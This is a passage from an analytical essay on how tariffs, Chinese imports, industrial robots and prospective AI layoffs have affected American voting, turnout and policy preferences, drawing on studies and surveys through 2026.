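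### Paying the farmers

Retaliation reduced employment at first, especially in farming, transportation and business services. The government responded with the Market Facilitation Program, which paid farmers more than $23 billion between late 2018 and early 2020. It paid $14.3 billion in 2019 alone, more than 14 times the budget for Trade Adjustment Assistance in 2010, one of that program's busiest years.

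The farm program was also much easier to use. A grain farmer received a fixed amount per acre without waiting for an investigator's decision. As a result, the money was poorly targeted, and farmers in North Dakota and Montana received large payments although retaliation had barely affected their crops.

Autor and colleagues find that the payments to farmers raised employment in the places that received the most, and that these places also shifted toward Trump. Both effects are statistically stronger than any comparable effect for workers in protected industries. The effects made little difference nationally because so few people live in those places, but they are some of the best evidence that compensation can win votes when it is large and arrives quickly. It helped that farmers were still in business and well organized, and that the president who had caused the damage needed to win their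 states.

### Republican losses in 2018

Republicans lost 40 House seats in November 2018, in the first election after the tariffs. Blanchard, Bown and Chor (2024), in *Did Trump's trade war impact the 2018 election?*, estimate that the trade war caused ten of these losses.

In the average county, exposure to the new American tariffs was $226 per worker, and exposure to foreign retaliation was $194. Republican candidates lost votes in counties more exposed to retaliation but did not gain votes in counties more protected by the American tariffs. The losses were largest in counties where Trump had narrowly lost in 2016, with 40 to 50 percent of the vote. In those counties, one standard deviation more exposure to retaliation was associated with a loss of 4.8 percentage points.

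Nationally, retaliation explains about one point of the five-point fall in the Republican share of the House vote. The estimate of ten lost seats has a range of about 3 to 16. The trade war was one of several unpopular policies that year. Blanchard and colleagues also attribute eight lost seats to the party's attempt to repeal Obama's health insurance law and fifteen to a new limit on deductions for state and local taxes.

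China appears to have wanted Republicans to do worse in the 2018 election. *Tariffs As Electoral Weapons* (Kim and Margalit, 2021) found that China aimed its tariffs at goods made in counties that supported Republicans. *Tariffs and Politics* also found that Republicans did worse in places exposed to retaliation, and it estimates that exports of the targeted goods fell by up to $15 billion that year.

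### Republican gains in 2020 and 2024

Presidential elections produced the opposite result. Autor and colleagues found that Trump's share of the two-party vote rose more in places protected by tariffs, both from 2016 to 2020 and from 2016 to 2024. The table shows the estimated effect of each policy in the average commuting zone, in percentage points.

| Policy | Employment rate, through 2019 | Employment rate, through 2023 | Trump's vote share, 2020 and 2024 |
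|---|---|---|---|
| American tariffs | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.81 |
| Foreign retaliation | −0.07 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Farm payments | +0.01 | +0.003 | +0.04 |

The estimated effect of American tariffs on Trump's vote is 2.3 times its standard error, so it is statistically significant, but not by a wide margin. Surveys also found that between 2018 and 2023, people in places protected by the tariffs became less likely to call themselves Democrats and somewhat more likely to call themselves Republicans. In October 2019, they were more likely than people elsewhere to support the tariffs, even after adjusting for how their area had voted in 2016.

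Many of the protected places were in swing states. The researchers calculate that without these effects Trump would have lost Wisconsin and Michigan in 2024. He would still have won the presidency, but his victory would have depended on a margin of about 4,000 votes in Pennsylvania. This calculation, like their earlier one for 2016, leaves out any nationwide effect on the vote. If higher prices reduced Trump's support everywhere, the tariffs could have hurt him overall.

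The two sets of results differ partly because the elections were different. Blanchard and colleagues also examined 2020 and found that protected counties shifted toward Trump, but that the tariffs had no effect on House races. In their October 2025 draft, Autor and colleagues found only a weak effect on elections to Congress. Voters apparently credited the tariffs to Trump more than to his party, and he was not on the ballot in 2018.

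Most of the farm payments came after the midterms, and the job losses from retaliation faded in later years. Autor and colleagues point out that in Blanchard's checks the effect of retaliation weakens when the analysis includes the 2019 tariffs and uses more detailed industry categories. The losses of 2018 were probably real, since several studies found them, but the estimate of ten seats is less certain than its margin of error suggests.

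### Why voters rewarded tariffs that brought no jobs

People in protected places might have believed that the tariffs were helping them when they were not. To test this, Autor and colleagues first checked whether people there were more aware of the tariffs. Google searches for "tariffs" jumped across the country whenever Trump announced new ones, but they were no more common in states with more protection.

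In a large annual survey that asks people whether their household income has risen over the past year, those in protected places were no more likely to say it had than people elsewhere. The researchers conclude that voters were rewarding Trump for confronting China and trying to defend American jobs, not for economic gains they had imagined.

Polls support this reading. In August 2019, 80 percent of Republican voters supported the administration's tariffs and 86 percent thought it necessary to confront China over trade. Yet 60 percent of them said American consumers were paying for the tariffs, and 37 percent said the tariffs hurt the United States more than China. In a survey of Midwestern farmers the same year, 76 percent agreed that farmers were bearing the brunt of China's retaliation, but only 30 percent opposed the policy.

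However, the income question rules out only the mistaken belief that the tariffs had raised one's own income. A retired machinist whose pension had not changed would truthfully report no gain, but might still believe the tariffs had saved the plant where his son worked or would bring another plant within a few years. Voters could also have thought things would have been worse without the tariffs. Many people may therefore have supported the tariffs because they expected jobs.

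Trump's estimated gain in vote share was 1.07 percentage points in the half of commuting zones that had suffered most from Chinese imports between 2000 and 2007, and 0.46 points in the other half. The researchers take this as a sign that voters valued the confrontation most where the past damage was greatest.

This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the hard-hit places also got much more protection. Their average exposure to the tariffs was 0.075, compared with 0.032 elsewhere. That is about 2.3 times as much, and their shift toward Trump was larger by about the same ratio. Voters in Martinsville may have responded to a given amount of protection just as voters in other towns did, but received more of it. The tariffs did win votes where the China shock had been worst, but the figures do not show that the shock made voters there more responsive to protection.

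### The tariffs of 2025 and 2026

Trump went much further after returning to office in January 2025. He claimed emergency powers under a 1977 law that does not mention tariffs, and used them to tax goods from nearly every country. The new duties on Chinese goods briefly reached 145 percent before the two governments agreed to a truce.

In early 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law did not give Trump the power to impose these tariffs. He replaced them with a 10 percent duty under another part of the 1974 trade law, which allows such a duty for only 150 days unless Congress extends it. He announced the next set of tariffs on July 23, a day before the temporary duty ran out (*Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries*, WTOP News, 2026). These were imposed under Section 301 on 60 countries, on the grounds that they had not done enough about forced labor (Datoc,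 *Trump reimposes new tariffs on 60 countries based on forced labor laws*, 2026). Law360's *US To Impose Widespread Tariffs As Temporary Duties Expire* gives the rates as 10 and 12.5 percent on most imports.

On November 25 the administration announced plans for more tariffs on China, the European Union, Taiwan and others, this time accusing them of producing more than they could sell at home (Scripps News, *US to hike tariffs on China, EU, Brazil and others*, 2026). The plans would raise duties on goods from 14 economies by 15 to 20 percent (The Star, *US proposes new tariffs on China a week after Trump-Xi summit*, 2026). The current truce with China is due to end on January 10, 2027 (Newsroom America, *USTR Pushes Three Section 301 Deadlines Into 2027*, 2026).

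American factories lost jobs during 2025, despite the highest tariffs in generations. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that manufacturers added 13,000 jobs in November 2026, while the economy as a whole lost 6,000. But Rainey credits the gain to massive investment in artificial intelligence, not to tariffs. Even at that pace, it would take more than six years to add the roughly one million factory jobs lost to Chinese imports.

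It is too early to know whether the tariffs of 2025 and 2026 will do more for employment than those of 2018 and 2019. One month's figures are weak evidence of a policy's effect, and companies can hardly plan new factories around tariffs whose legal basis has changed twice in a year. Nobody has yet measured the newer tariffs' effect on votes as carefully as that of the earlier ones.

### How much of this was due to voters

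Most Americans did not call for a trade war. Autor and colleagues note that majority opinion never turned against globalization, even as trade became more partisan. In an October 2019 survey, half of Americans supported the tariffs on Chinese goods and 34 percent supported those on steel and aluminum.

Researchers disagree about whether opinion changed in the places that mattered. According to the Niskanen Center's *Did Chinese Trade Competition Increase Nativism and Elect Trump?* (2019), James Bisbee found that people living near businesses hurt by Chinese competition became more hostile to trade and immigration. Francesco Ruggieri found no change in attitudes toward trade, but did find that Chinese competition helped Republicans.

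Voters could also have changed policy by helping to elect Trump, whatever they thought about tariffs. But the 2016 election was close enough that many other things could have decided it. Trump also held his views on trade long before the China shock, which gave him a larger audience for them. In 1987 he bought full-page newspaper advertisements complaining that Japan was taking advantage of the United States.

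Trump's views on trade differed from his party's. *Trump, China, and the Republicans* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the Republicans as the party most supportive of free trade for half a century. Most of his rivals for the 2016 nomination would probably not have started a trade war, even if the same voters had elected them. Trump also did not behave as if he were following the polls. He raised tariffs again in 2019, after his party lost seats in farm country in 2018. He could not have known how many of those losses were due to trade, but newspapers had been warning about harm to soybean farmers for months.

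The TPP is better evidence that voters influenced trade policy. Clinton had once praised the agreement, but she turned against it because opposing it had become the safer position in a Democratic primary and in the industrial states. The United States would probably have stayed out of the TPP whoever won in 2016. Clinton seems much less likely to have taxed most imports from China.

Rivalry with China is another explanation for the tariffs. By 2018 many officials in both parties saw China as a military and technological threat, including some who cared little about lost factory jobs. This helps explain why Biden kept the tariffs on Chinese goods and raised the one on electric cars to 100 percent, but let in set amounts of steel from Europe, Japan and Britain without Trump's tariff. If he had mainly wanted to please steel towns, he would have had no reason to treat Chinese and European steel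 differently. But rivalry with China can't explain why Trump taxed Canadian aluminum in 2018 or goods from 60 countries in 2026.

These motives would have mattered little if tariffs had needed a majority in Congress. Most trade stayed free when trade policy went through Congress, as with the USMCA, but the average tariff on Chinese goods rose almost sevenfold in two years when a president could act alone. In 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the main legal basis for the tariffs, and within months the administration had replaced them under other laws. Its official reasons have included national security, an emergency, forced labor and overproduction, which suggests that it chose the tariffs before the reasons.

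These powers had existed since 1962 and 1974, though, and earlier presidents had used them sparingly. Using them widely required a president who wanted to and who did not expect it to lose him the next election. The backlash probably contributed most to the second condition. It made a candidate who promised tariffs a plausible nominee in a party that favored free trade, and it left Democrats unwilling to defend the old policy. It had much less influence on how high the tariffs were or which countries they hit.

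Voters probably did more to keep the tariffs in place than to start them. By 2021, a president who removed them would have risked losing Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania in return for slightly lower prices that few people would have noticed. Businesses that benefited also had a reason to defend them, because Section 301 tariffs lapse after four years unless such a company asks to keep them. In October 2026 the administration extended Trump's first-term tariffs on about $50 billion of Chinese goods after American businesses requested it, according to Law360's *USTR Keeps China Tariffs After Industry Push For Extension*. Trade Adjustment Assistance had no such defenders when it came up for renewal.

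## Industrial robots and the blame that fell on trade

Machines have also eliminated many American factory jobs, and tariffs can't protect workers from automation. Industrial robots are machines that work without an operator and that companies can reprogram for different tasks, such as welding and packaging. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimate that each additional industrial robot leaves about six fewer people employed.

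Factory automation is the closest test of whether machines provoke the same backlash as imports, and so far they have provoked some of that backlash. Workers exposed to automation moved away from the Democrats, and places with more robots shifted toward Trump. But automation also kept people from voting, and much of the resulting anger was directed at foreigners.

### Computer-controlled machine tools

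Machinists once guided lathes and presses by hand. From the 1970s, metalworking factories switched to computer numerical control (CNC), in which a program and sensors direct the tool. The factories then needed fewer production workers, especially those with no education beyond high school.

*The Political Fallout of Machine Tool Automation in the Mid-20th-Century United States* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2024) found that workers more exposed to computer-controlled machine tools had less confidence in American institutions and weaker ties to the Democratic Party. It measured exposure by combining each industry's 1958 stock of tools with the later spread of computer control among tools of each type sold by Japan, Germany and Italy, the main exporters. For example, suppose an industry's tools were half lathes and half presses by value. If 60 percent of lathes and 10 percent of presses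 later came with computer control, the industry's exposure would be 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 10, or 35 percent.

They matched these figures to the General Social Survey, which asks Americans how much confidence they have in 12 institutions, including Congress, big companies, the press and the military. In the early 1970s, the average American had at least some confidence in 83 percent of them. In a working draft of the study, Boustan and colleagues estimate that 10 points more exposure, about the gap between the most and least exposed metal industries, lowered that share by 3.6 percentage points. The drop was 6.1 points in the South, where fewer workers belonged to unions.

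Workers appeared to lose confidence in every institution except the military, although the declines were individually significant only for organized labor, the press and Congress. They did not single out the companies that had bought the machines, so this looks more like general disillusionment than anger at automation.

The same increase in exposure reduced the share of workers who called themselves Democrats by 11 to 13 points. Because metal manufacturing employed only about 9 percent of adults, CNC explains an estimated 6 percent of the national decline in Democratic identification from 1970 to 1990, and 3 percent of the decline in confidence. The survey covered only people who still worked in the affected industries, not those who had lost their jobs and left. If Democrats were more likely to leave, the remaining workers would have looked less Democratic even if nobody had changed their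 mind.

The effects on elections are less certain. In the published chapter, more exposed places in the South gave third-party candidates a larger share of the vote and had lower turnout. In the draft, Republicans also gained in the South, but turnout fell outside the South instead. The draft found no statistically significant effect on party votes or turnout nationwide. The survey results are therefore better evidence than the regional voting results.

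Ross Perot won the largest third-party vote in the later elections. In 1992, a machinist who had lost work to a computer-controlled lathe could vote for Perot, who blamed job losses on Mexico, but no major candidate campaigned against machine tools.

### Robots and the 2016 election

In *Political Machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) looked for similar effects from robots in Trump's first victory. They measured how many robots each American industry added per thousand workers between 2011 and 2015, and used the shift-share method to estimate each place's exposure from these figures. They then compared the Republican share of each county's vote in 2012 and 2016.

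Trump improved on Mitt Romney's result by 1.3 percentage points more in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots than in one at the 25th. But counties with more robots also had fewer college graduates and higher unemployment. The gap shrank to about 0.4 points when the researchers compared only counties in the same state and adjusted for such differences, for exposure to Chinese imports and for the importance of manufacturing.

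Companies might have bought robots where the local economy was already changing in ways that also affected votes. To avoid this problem, Frey and colleagues predicted each place's exposure from the industries it had in 1980, which raised the gap to about 0.9 points. They also tried using the spread of robots in ten European countries, much as Autor and colleagues had used Chinese exports to other rich countries. In their March 2018 draft, they report that with all the adjustments included, European robots predicted American exposure so poorly that the resulting estimate was barely larger than its standard error. This failure matters because the second method was their best protection against the possibility that something in the American economy had caused both the robots and the votes.

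The draft also asks who would have won if exposure to robots had risen less.

| Rise in exposure to robots | States that switch to Clinton | Electoral votes, Trump–Clinton |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | None | 306–232 |
| 10% smaller | Michigan | 290–248 |
| 75% smaller | Michigan, Wisconsin | 280–258 |
| 95% smaller | Michigan, Wisconsin, Pennsylvania | 260–278 |

Clinton would have become president only if almost none of the increase had happened, and even then she would have won Pennsylvania by 0.01 percentage points, or a few hundred votes. This calculation uses the larger of the two estimates above. With the smaller one, only Michigan would have switched, and Trump would still have won. In an earlier draft of *Political Machinery*, robot adoption needed to be only 2 percent lower for Clinton to win.

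The robot data cover only 19 broad industries, far fewer than the import data, so one or two industries, such as carmaking, could more easily drive the results. Robots probably helped Trump somewhat in the places that used them most, but the evidence that he would have lost without them is weak.

European research also links automation to support for the far right. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites a study by Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig, who found that people more vulnerable to robots in 13 Western European countries were more likely to support radical-right parties. In Austria, Bekhtiar (2025) attributes about a third of the far right's gains between 1995 and 2019 to the decline of manufacturing employment, with trade and automation contributing roughly equally.

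Jane Gingrich, however, found that automation increased support for mainstream politicians. *What is Work For?* (2026) also cites her finding that generous welfare benefits did little to soften the political reaction to earlier technological change. Her finding is less encouraging about compensating workers than the American research on Trade Adjustment Assistance, which linked approved claims to a smaller backlash.

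### Similar income losses, different turnout

The studies above mostly examine whom people voted for. *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US* (Chugunova, Keller and Samila, 2023) examines whether they voted at all, and compares the effects of robots and Chinese imports in the same places and years. A later version, published in an economics journal in 2026, reaches the same main conclusions. *When Job Losses Feel Inevitable, Voters Stay Home* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a blog post from a German research network, summarizes that version.

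The researchers studied changes in the number of votes from 2000 to 2008 and from 2008 to 2016. They used robot adoption in five European countries and Chinese exports to other rich countries to separate each shock from local conditions. They also adjusted for growth in the number of eligible voters, migration, campaign spending and whether a state was competitive. The table shows the 2023 estimates for one standard deviation more exposure, which for robots is about half a robot per thousand workers.

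| Outcome | Robots | Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual household income per adult | −$571 | −$762 |
| Growth in manufacturing employment | about −1 point | about −5 points |
| Growth in votes for president over eight years | −1.0 point | +0.6 points |
| Growth in votes for the House over eight years | −1.3 points | +1.8 points |

The two income losses are statistically indistinguishable. The estimated effect of robots on the presidential vote is 3.8 times its standard error, while the estimated effect of imports is about the same size as its standard error, so it could easily be zero. The increase in House votes in places exposed to imports is only marginally significant.

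Each additional robot per thousand workers reduced turnout by about 13 voters per thousand workers, or 13 voters per robot. American companies added about 80,000 robots in an average eight-year period, so the researchers estimate that automation reduced presidential turnout by about a million votes per period, roughly 1 percent of the 105 million cast in 2000. Like the national totals for jobs lost to China, this estimate assumes that robots did not affect turnout in places without them.

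If each robot eliminates about six jobs but leads 13 people to stop voting, many of those 13 can't have lost their own jobs to the robot. They may have been relatives or neighbors of people who lost jobs, or workers who expected to be next. In the General Social Survey, people with a higher personal risk of automation were more likely to think they would lose their jobs within a year, and a one-standard-deviation increase in that risk reduced the likelihood that they had voted by about 12 percentage points. Exposure to Chinese imports had no clear effect on whether individuals voted.

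The 12-point figure is probably too high. The researchers predicted each person's occupation from characteristics such as education, sex and father's occupation, because automation may already have pushed some people out of their old occupations. They adjusted for schooling and income, but someone whose father did manual work might be less likely to vote for reasons unrelated to robots. Brookings' *Automation and the radicalization of America* reports a similar correlation. Americans in jobs susceptible to automation were less engaged in politics and more pessimistic about whether their voice matters.

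The comparison between robots and imports is also imperfect because imports reduced manufacturing employment much more, although the two shocks reduced incomes by similar amounts. Import competition often closes a whole plant, so workers lose their jobs at the same time, share a grievance and see the closure reported in the local newspaper. A company that buys robots may instead stop replacing people who retire. Part of the difference in turnout could therefore come from how people lost work rather than from whether robots or imports were the cause.

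Lower turnout may also explain some of Trump's apparent gains. If 20 Democrats stay home in a county of 1,000 voters split evenly between the parties, the Republican share rises from 50 to 51 percent without the party gaining a vote. Chugunova and colleagues estimate a loss of that size, about 2 percent of votes, for each additional robot per thousand workers. Frey and colleagues' preferred estimate is that the same increase in robots raised Trump's share by 1.3 points. If nearly all the missing voters were Democrats, abstention could account for most of that rise. That is an upper limit, and the two teams studied different years, but a shift in vote shares is not enough to show that displaced workers became Trump supporters.

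### Layoffs that seem inevitable

To find out why robots and imports affected turnout differently, Chugunova and colleagues recruited 835 Americans online in early 2021. Each read a newspaper-style article about layoffs at a factory. In one version, the company had introduced labor-saving technology; in another, it faced foreign competition, especially from China; and in a third, it was restructuring under new management practices.

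The participants thought the layoffs were equally damaging whatever the cause. But they disagreed about whether anyone could have prevented them.

| Cause of the layoffs | Layoffs were inevitable | Federal government could have prevented them |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | 49.5% | 6% |
| Foreign trade | 30.3% | 21% |
| Restructuring | 36.8% | 3% |

The researchers suggest that people vote partly to get the government to act. If people think the government can stop imports but not machines, they have less reason to vote when machines are the problem.

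This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. Participants in all three groups agreed strongly that voting is important, and nobody checked whether those who read about automation were later less likely to vote. Participants were also younger than the country as a whole, with an average age of 36, and slightly more liberal. Only 3 percent thought the government could have prevented the layoffs due to restructuring, so trade may be the unusual case. Americans may see most layoffs as a private matter between companies and workers but make an exception when foreigners are involved.

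People who consider automation inevitable may still want the government to act. Only 9 percent of those who read about automation thought the government should do nothing, compared with 5 percent of those who read about trade. Those who read about automation were also more likely to say that politicians pay too little attention to the problem. They seem to have wanted help but doubted that anyone could have saved the jobs.

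### Campaigns that talked about trade

Chugunova and colleagues conclude from television advertising in the 2008 and 2016 campaigns that presidential campaigns were steering voters toward blaming trade. Campaigns spent less on ads in areas more exposed to robots. The ads that did run there were more likely to mention jobs together with trade, and less likely to mention jobs without trade or to discuss social security. The advertising database had no category for automation, so the researchers could not count ads about it.

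The paper describes a possible feedback loop in which people don't vote because politicians offer them nothing, and politicians then ignore them because they don't vote. The evidence fits this but can't show where the loop starts. Campaigns might also spend less in these places for other reasons, such as cheaper advertising, which would lower spending even if they ran the same number of ads. The number of ads did fall, but by less than spending.

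Trump himself campaigned in these places in 2016. Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Robotization and the Political Response of Politicians*, found that one standard deviation more exposure to robots brought a commuting zone roughly 0.8 more Trump visits in October and 0.5 more in November, while Clinton's visits showed no clear pattern. The October result is only marginally significant. The estimates also do not adjust for whether a state was competitive, so Trump might have visited Michigan and Ohio as often if their factories had used no robots.

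In a June 2016 speech at an aluminum recycling plant in Monessen, Pennsylvania, Donald Trump blamed politicians who had moved "our jobs, our wealth and our factories to Mexico and overseas". In *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) found that 29 of his tweets through April 2020 mentioned automation, robots or technology, while at least 528 mentioned trade or tariffs.

Petrova and colleagues found that in areas with a lot of manufacturing, representatives from places with more robots voted somewhat more conservatively in 2016, after accounting for their 2012 records. This general move to the right did not address robots specifically, whereas House members from districts hit hard by Chinese imports changed their votes specifically on trade.

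### Blaming foreigners for what machines did

Workers threatened by machines often oppose foreign competition instead. In the 2016 American National Election Studies, people in occupations at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and favor immigration restrictions. The pattern also appeared among people in jobs such as teaching and waiting tables, which face little competition from imports.

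These workers are not simply unaware of automation. In a 2014 poll of Americans aged 25 to 54 without jobs, which Frey and colleagues cite, 35 percent of those able to work said technology was a reason they were not working, and 32 percent said jobs going overseas was. The usual explanation, that workers misunderstand what threatens them because a factory's move to Mexico makes the news while few outsiders notice when a factory buys a robot, is therefore incomplete.

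Wu (2023), in *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, suggests instead that people understand the threat from automation but prefer another remedy. Surveys over a decade show that Americans like technology even though they worry about losing jobs to it. In an experiment, Wu found that people who learned about the threat became more supportive of policies against outsiders, which they believed could improve wages and employment at home. On this account, a worker who fears a robot may support a tariff or a limit on immigration because it could save some other job and doesn't require giving up the benefits of technology.

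Earlier experiments give mixed results. According to Chaudoin and Mangini, Baobao Zhang's "No Rage Against the Machines" found that telling Americans about automation had little effect on their views about trade or redistribution. Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik found that describing layoffs due to globalization increased support for protection and reduced support for compensating workers. It therefore seems easier to turn people against imports by telling them about imports than by telling them about robots. Wu's result is good evidence that blame can shift from machines to foreigners, but Zhang's suggests that mentioning automation doesn't always have this effect.

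Chaudoin and Mangini think the explanation is economic nationalism, the desire for one's country to be self-sufficient. American companies develop much of the technology that replaces workers, so a nationalist who wants to protect factory jobs may hesitate to restrict it. Tariffs avoid this conflict because they both protect American jobs and reduce dependence on foreigners. Attacking automation would therefore divide nationalist voters whom a politician can unite by attacking imports.

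This could also explain why workers hurt by trade have asked for tariffs more than for money. The more protection they get, the less compensation they need. If a factory closure would cost workers $10 million and a tariff would prevent $8 million of that loss, only $2 million would be left to compensate. Compensation also doesn't address a nationalist's objection to depending on imports.

To test the theory, Chaudoin and Mangini showed Americans a news article about layoffs at a car plant. They varied whether machines or other workers had replaced the employees, and whether the replacement came from the United States or abroad. People favored redistribution over restrictions more when an American company's machines had taken the jobs than when foreign workers had. They shifted toward restrictions when the machines were foreign instead of American, and toward redistribution when the jobs had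 moved to another American state instead of abroad.

People's responses therefore depended on the replacement's nationality as well as on whether it was a machine. If this is right, Americans might be much more willing to restrict technology that they associate with China. But the experiment measured how people weighed two remedies against each other, so a shift toward redistribution doesn't mean that they opposed limits on American machines. The theory also depends on where voters believe machines come from. Japan, Germany and Italy were the leading exporters of machine tools while computer-controlled (CNC) tools were spreading, yet American workers did not form a large movement against imported ones.

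### Why almost no policy restricted robots

Before the Industrial Revolution, rulers often banned labor-saving technology because they feared unrest, as Frey and colleagues describe. The British government later sided with manufacturers. When textile workers, most of whom could not vote, smashed machines between 1811 and 1813, it sent 12,000 troops against them, more than Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's forces in 1808.

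In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 58 percent of Americans said there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can replace with machines, even if the machines are better and cheaper. But when the American National Election Studies asked people in 2016 to name the country's most important problem, only three of 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology. Because so few people saw automation as a top problem, a politician could ignore the majority in Pew's survey without losing many votes.

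The reactions that automation produced put little pressure on anyone to restrict it. People who did not vote added no pressure, those who blamed foreigners strengthened the demand for tariffs and immigration limits, and those who voted for anti-establishment candidates helped elect people with no plans to regulate robots. In the case of Chinese imports, voters and politicians at least disagreed about a policy that would have affected the cause of the layoffs.

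Unions were the most likely organizations to demand limits on robots, but many had long ago accepted management's right to introduce machines. In 1950 the car workers' union and the manufacturers settled years of strikes with a deal known as the Treaty of Detroit, which let the companies decide how to organize production while the union bargained over pay and working conditions. *Unions and robots*, a study of 2004 to 2014, finds that robots later reduced union membership and left unions with fewer resources for politics, and that members of Congress from places more exposed to robots became less likely to vote with unions. Unions had little success in restricting industrial robots, though some have since won limits on automation.

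Imports and robots also affected employers differently. A furniture manufacturer losing sales to China could join its workers in asking for a tariff, while a carmaker that had just bought robots had good reason to oppose a limit on them. Chugunova and colleagues suspect that legislators respond to local job losses mainly when owners and workers want the same thing, which is more common with imports than with automation.

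The law also made imports easier to restrict than robots. Trump could tax Chinese goods without a vote in Congress, but the powers he used did not let him limit the robots already installed in an Ohio factory. A general restriction on robots would have required Congress to pass a new law defining what counted as a robot.

Import restrictions may even have encouraged automation. Companies can cut labor costs by importing parts or by using machines to make them at home, so a tariff on foreign parts makes the machines more attractive. The companies that Trump's first-term tariffs protected put more money into machinery than into hiring. Workers who voted for tariffs because they feared losing their jobs may therefore have encouraged investment in machines that could replace them.

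## Surveys comparing AI layoffs with offshoring

Chinese imports had been rising for well over a decade before economists could measure their effect on votes. To gauge reactions to AI sooner, researchers have described hypothetical layoffs to people and asked how they would respond. In the most direct comparison, Americans and Canadians accepted AI more readily than offshoring, in which a company moves work to another country. But they answered in November 2023, before many people had seen anyone lose a job to AI. Democrats were more comfortable with AI than Republicans at the time, but by late 2026 they were more worried about it.

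### The same layoffs with a different cause

Magistro, Borwein and colleagues surveyed 6,000 people in the two countries for *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization* (2025). They wrote 81 scenarios in which AI or offshoring changed jobs and prices. Each person saw four at random, either all about AI or all about offshoring. In one scenario, AI cut the price of smartphones by 50 percent, eliminated 25 percent of factory jobs and increased data science jobs by 25 percent. In another, 25 percent of customer service jobs disappeared while prices and factory jobs stayed the same.

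This kind of study, called a conjoint experiment, varies several features at once, and researchers use people's reactions to work out how much each one matters. Suppose scenarios in which prices fall by half get an average of 60 points of support out of 100, and scenarios with unchanged prices get 45. The researchers paired job changes with prices at random, so both sets of scenarios have the same job changes on average, and the 15-point gap must come from prices. If losing a quarter of factory jobs lowers support by 10 points, people care more about that price cut than about those jobs. The researchers also randomly assigned people to judge either AI or offshoring, so any difference in support between otherwise identical scenarios reflects how people feel about the cause.

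People supported AI more than offshoring, and Democrats preferred it by the largest margin. Price changes affected support at least as much as job changes did. In *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* (2024), Magistro and colleagues add that support for AI fell when it was linked to job losses. Democrats were generally optimistic about AI even when it displaced workers, while Republicans became more skeptical if it threatened jobs.

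The result on prices seems to conflict with the history of trade, in which cheaper Chinese goods did little to offset anger over closed factories. The most likely reason is that the experiment told people why the phone was cheaper, which shoppers rarely know. Also, almost everyone buys phones, but few of the 6,000 respondents worked in a factory, so the average response could show a strong interest in prices even if the workers at risk cared only about their jobs. The finding is therefore better evidence of how much disruption the general public would tolerate than of how displaced workers would vote.

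Other experiments support the finding that people prefer AI to offshoring. McGill University's *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders* (2026) reports that Leonardo Baccini and colleagues described 1,000 layoffs to 3,500 Americans, and only offshoring increased their demand for authoritarian-style leaders. If AI and offshoring destroyed the same number of jobs in the same places, AI would probably cause less anger, but it could still cause a larger backlash if it displaced many more people.

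### Support for retraining and for immigration limits

The researchers also asked people to rate their support for different government responses from 1 (strong opposition) to 5 (strong support). They published the ratings in *The Coming AI Backlash* (2025), an essay in Foreign Affairs.

| Policy | All respondents | US Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Worker retraining | about 4 | about 3.5 |
| Immigration limits | 3.4 | 4.0 |
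| Trade limits | 3.2 | 3.5 |

Regulation came second overall and more social spending third, though Republicans were much less keen on the spending. The researchers write that people ranked retraining first regardless of party, but in their own figures Republicans preferred immigration limits to retraining. The midpoint of the scale is 3, so the average respondent was close to neutral on trade limits.

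These ratings don't show what people would choose if they had to give something up. A person could rate both retraining and immigration limits a 4 without deciding which deserved the money or which would determine their vote. Retraining was the main benefit of Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress let expire, so a high rating doesn't guarantee that anyone will defend a program once it exists.

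Magistro and colleagues think politicians may choose immigration limits anyway. The Foreign Affairs essay gives three reasons: a government can deport people without passing new laws, it can count the results, and voters get someone to blame. The history of tariffs supports the first reason, since American trade policy changed most when a president could act without Congress. But limiting immigration would not stop an insurance company from using AI to process claims, and if the limits raised wages, the company would have more reason to use AI.

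A politician can also oppose immigration while promoting AI. Magistro and colleagues describe a proposal by the Parti Québécois, a nationalist party in Quebec, to fill labor shortages with automation and robots instead of immigrants. Japanese politicians have made similar arguments. If a party in the United States adopted this position, it could win votes from people who fear losing their jobs while speeding up the technology that threatens those jobs.

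### Beliefs about who wins and who loses

People's preferred policies depend partly on what they think AI does to the economy. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how AI would affect companies, consumers and workers. They then used latent class analysis to group people with similar patterns of answers. For example, if people who expect AI to replace workers also tend to expect higher prices and lower wages, the method puts them in one group without using their age, income or party.

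It found four groups. "Substituters" think AI will replace workers, and "Complementers" think it will make workers more skilled and productive. Substituters slightly outnumbered Complementers. The other two groups, the "Skeptics" and the "Uncertains", had no settled view.

Substituters favored policies that would delay job losses, such as taxes on automation and caps on immigration. Complementers preferred to help workers adapt through retraining or wage insurance. In the United States, Substituters leaned Republican and Complementers leaned Democratic.

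Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit these divisions. The survey shows that the beliefs and policy preferences are correlated, but it can't show that one causes the other. A Republican who had wanted less immigration for years would probably choose an immigration cap whatever the question was about. A campaign or a wave of layoffs could still persuade the Skeptics and Uncertains either way. Politicians may not share their voters' views. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI*, which compared 1,100 local Canadian politicians with 5,510 of their constituents, found that the two groups differed systematically in what they expected AI to do.

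Magistro is now surveying 2,000 Americans in each of four rounds over 18 months to see whether people change groups as AI spreads, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*. Until the results are available, a change in the parties' positions could mean either that individuals changed their minds about AI or that people with different beliefs changed parties.

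### What happens when politicians talk about AI

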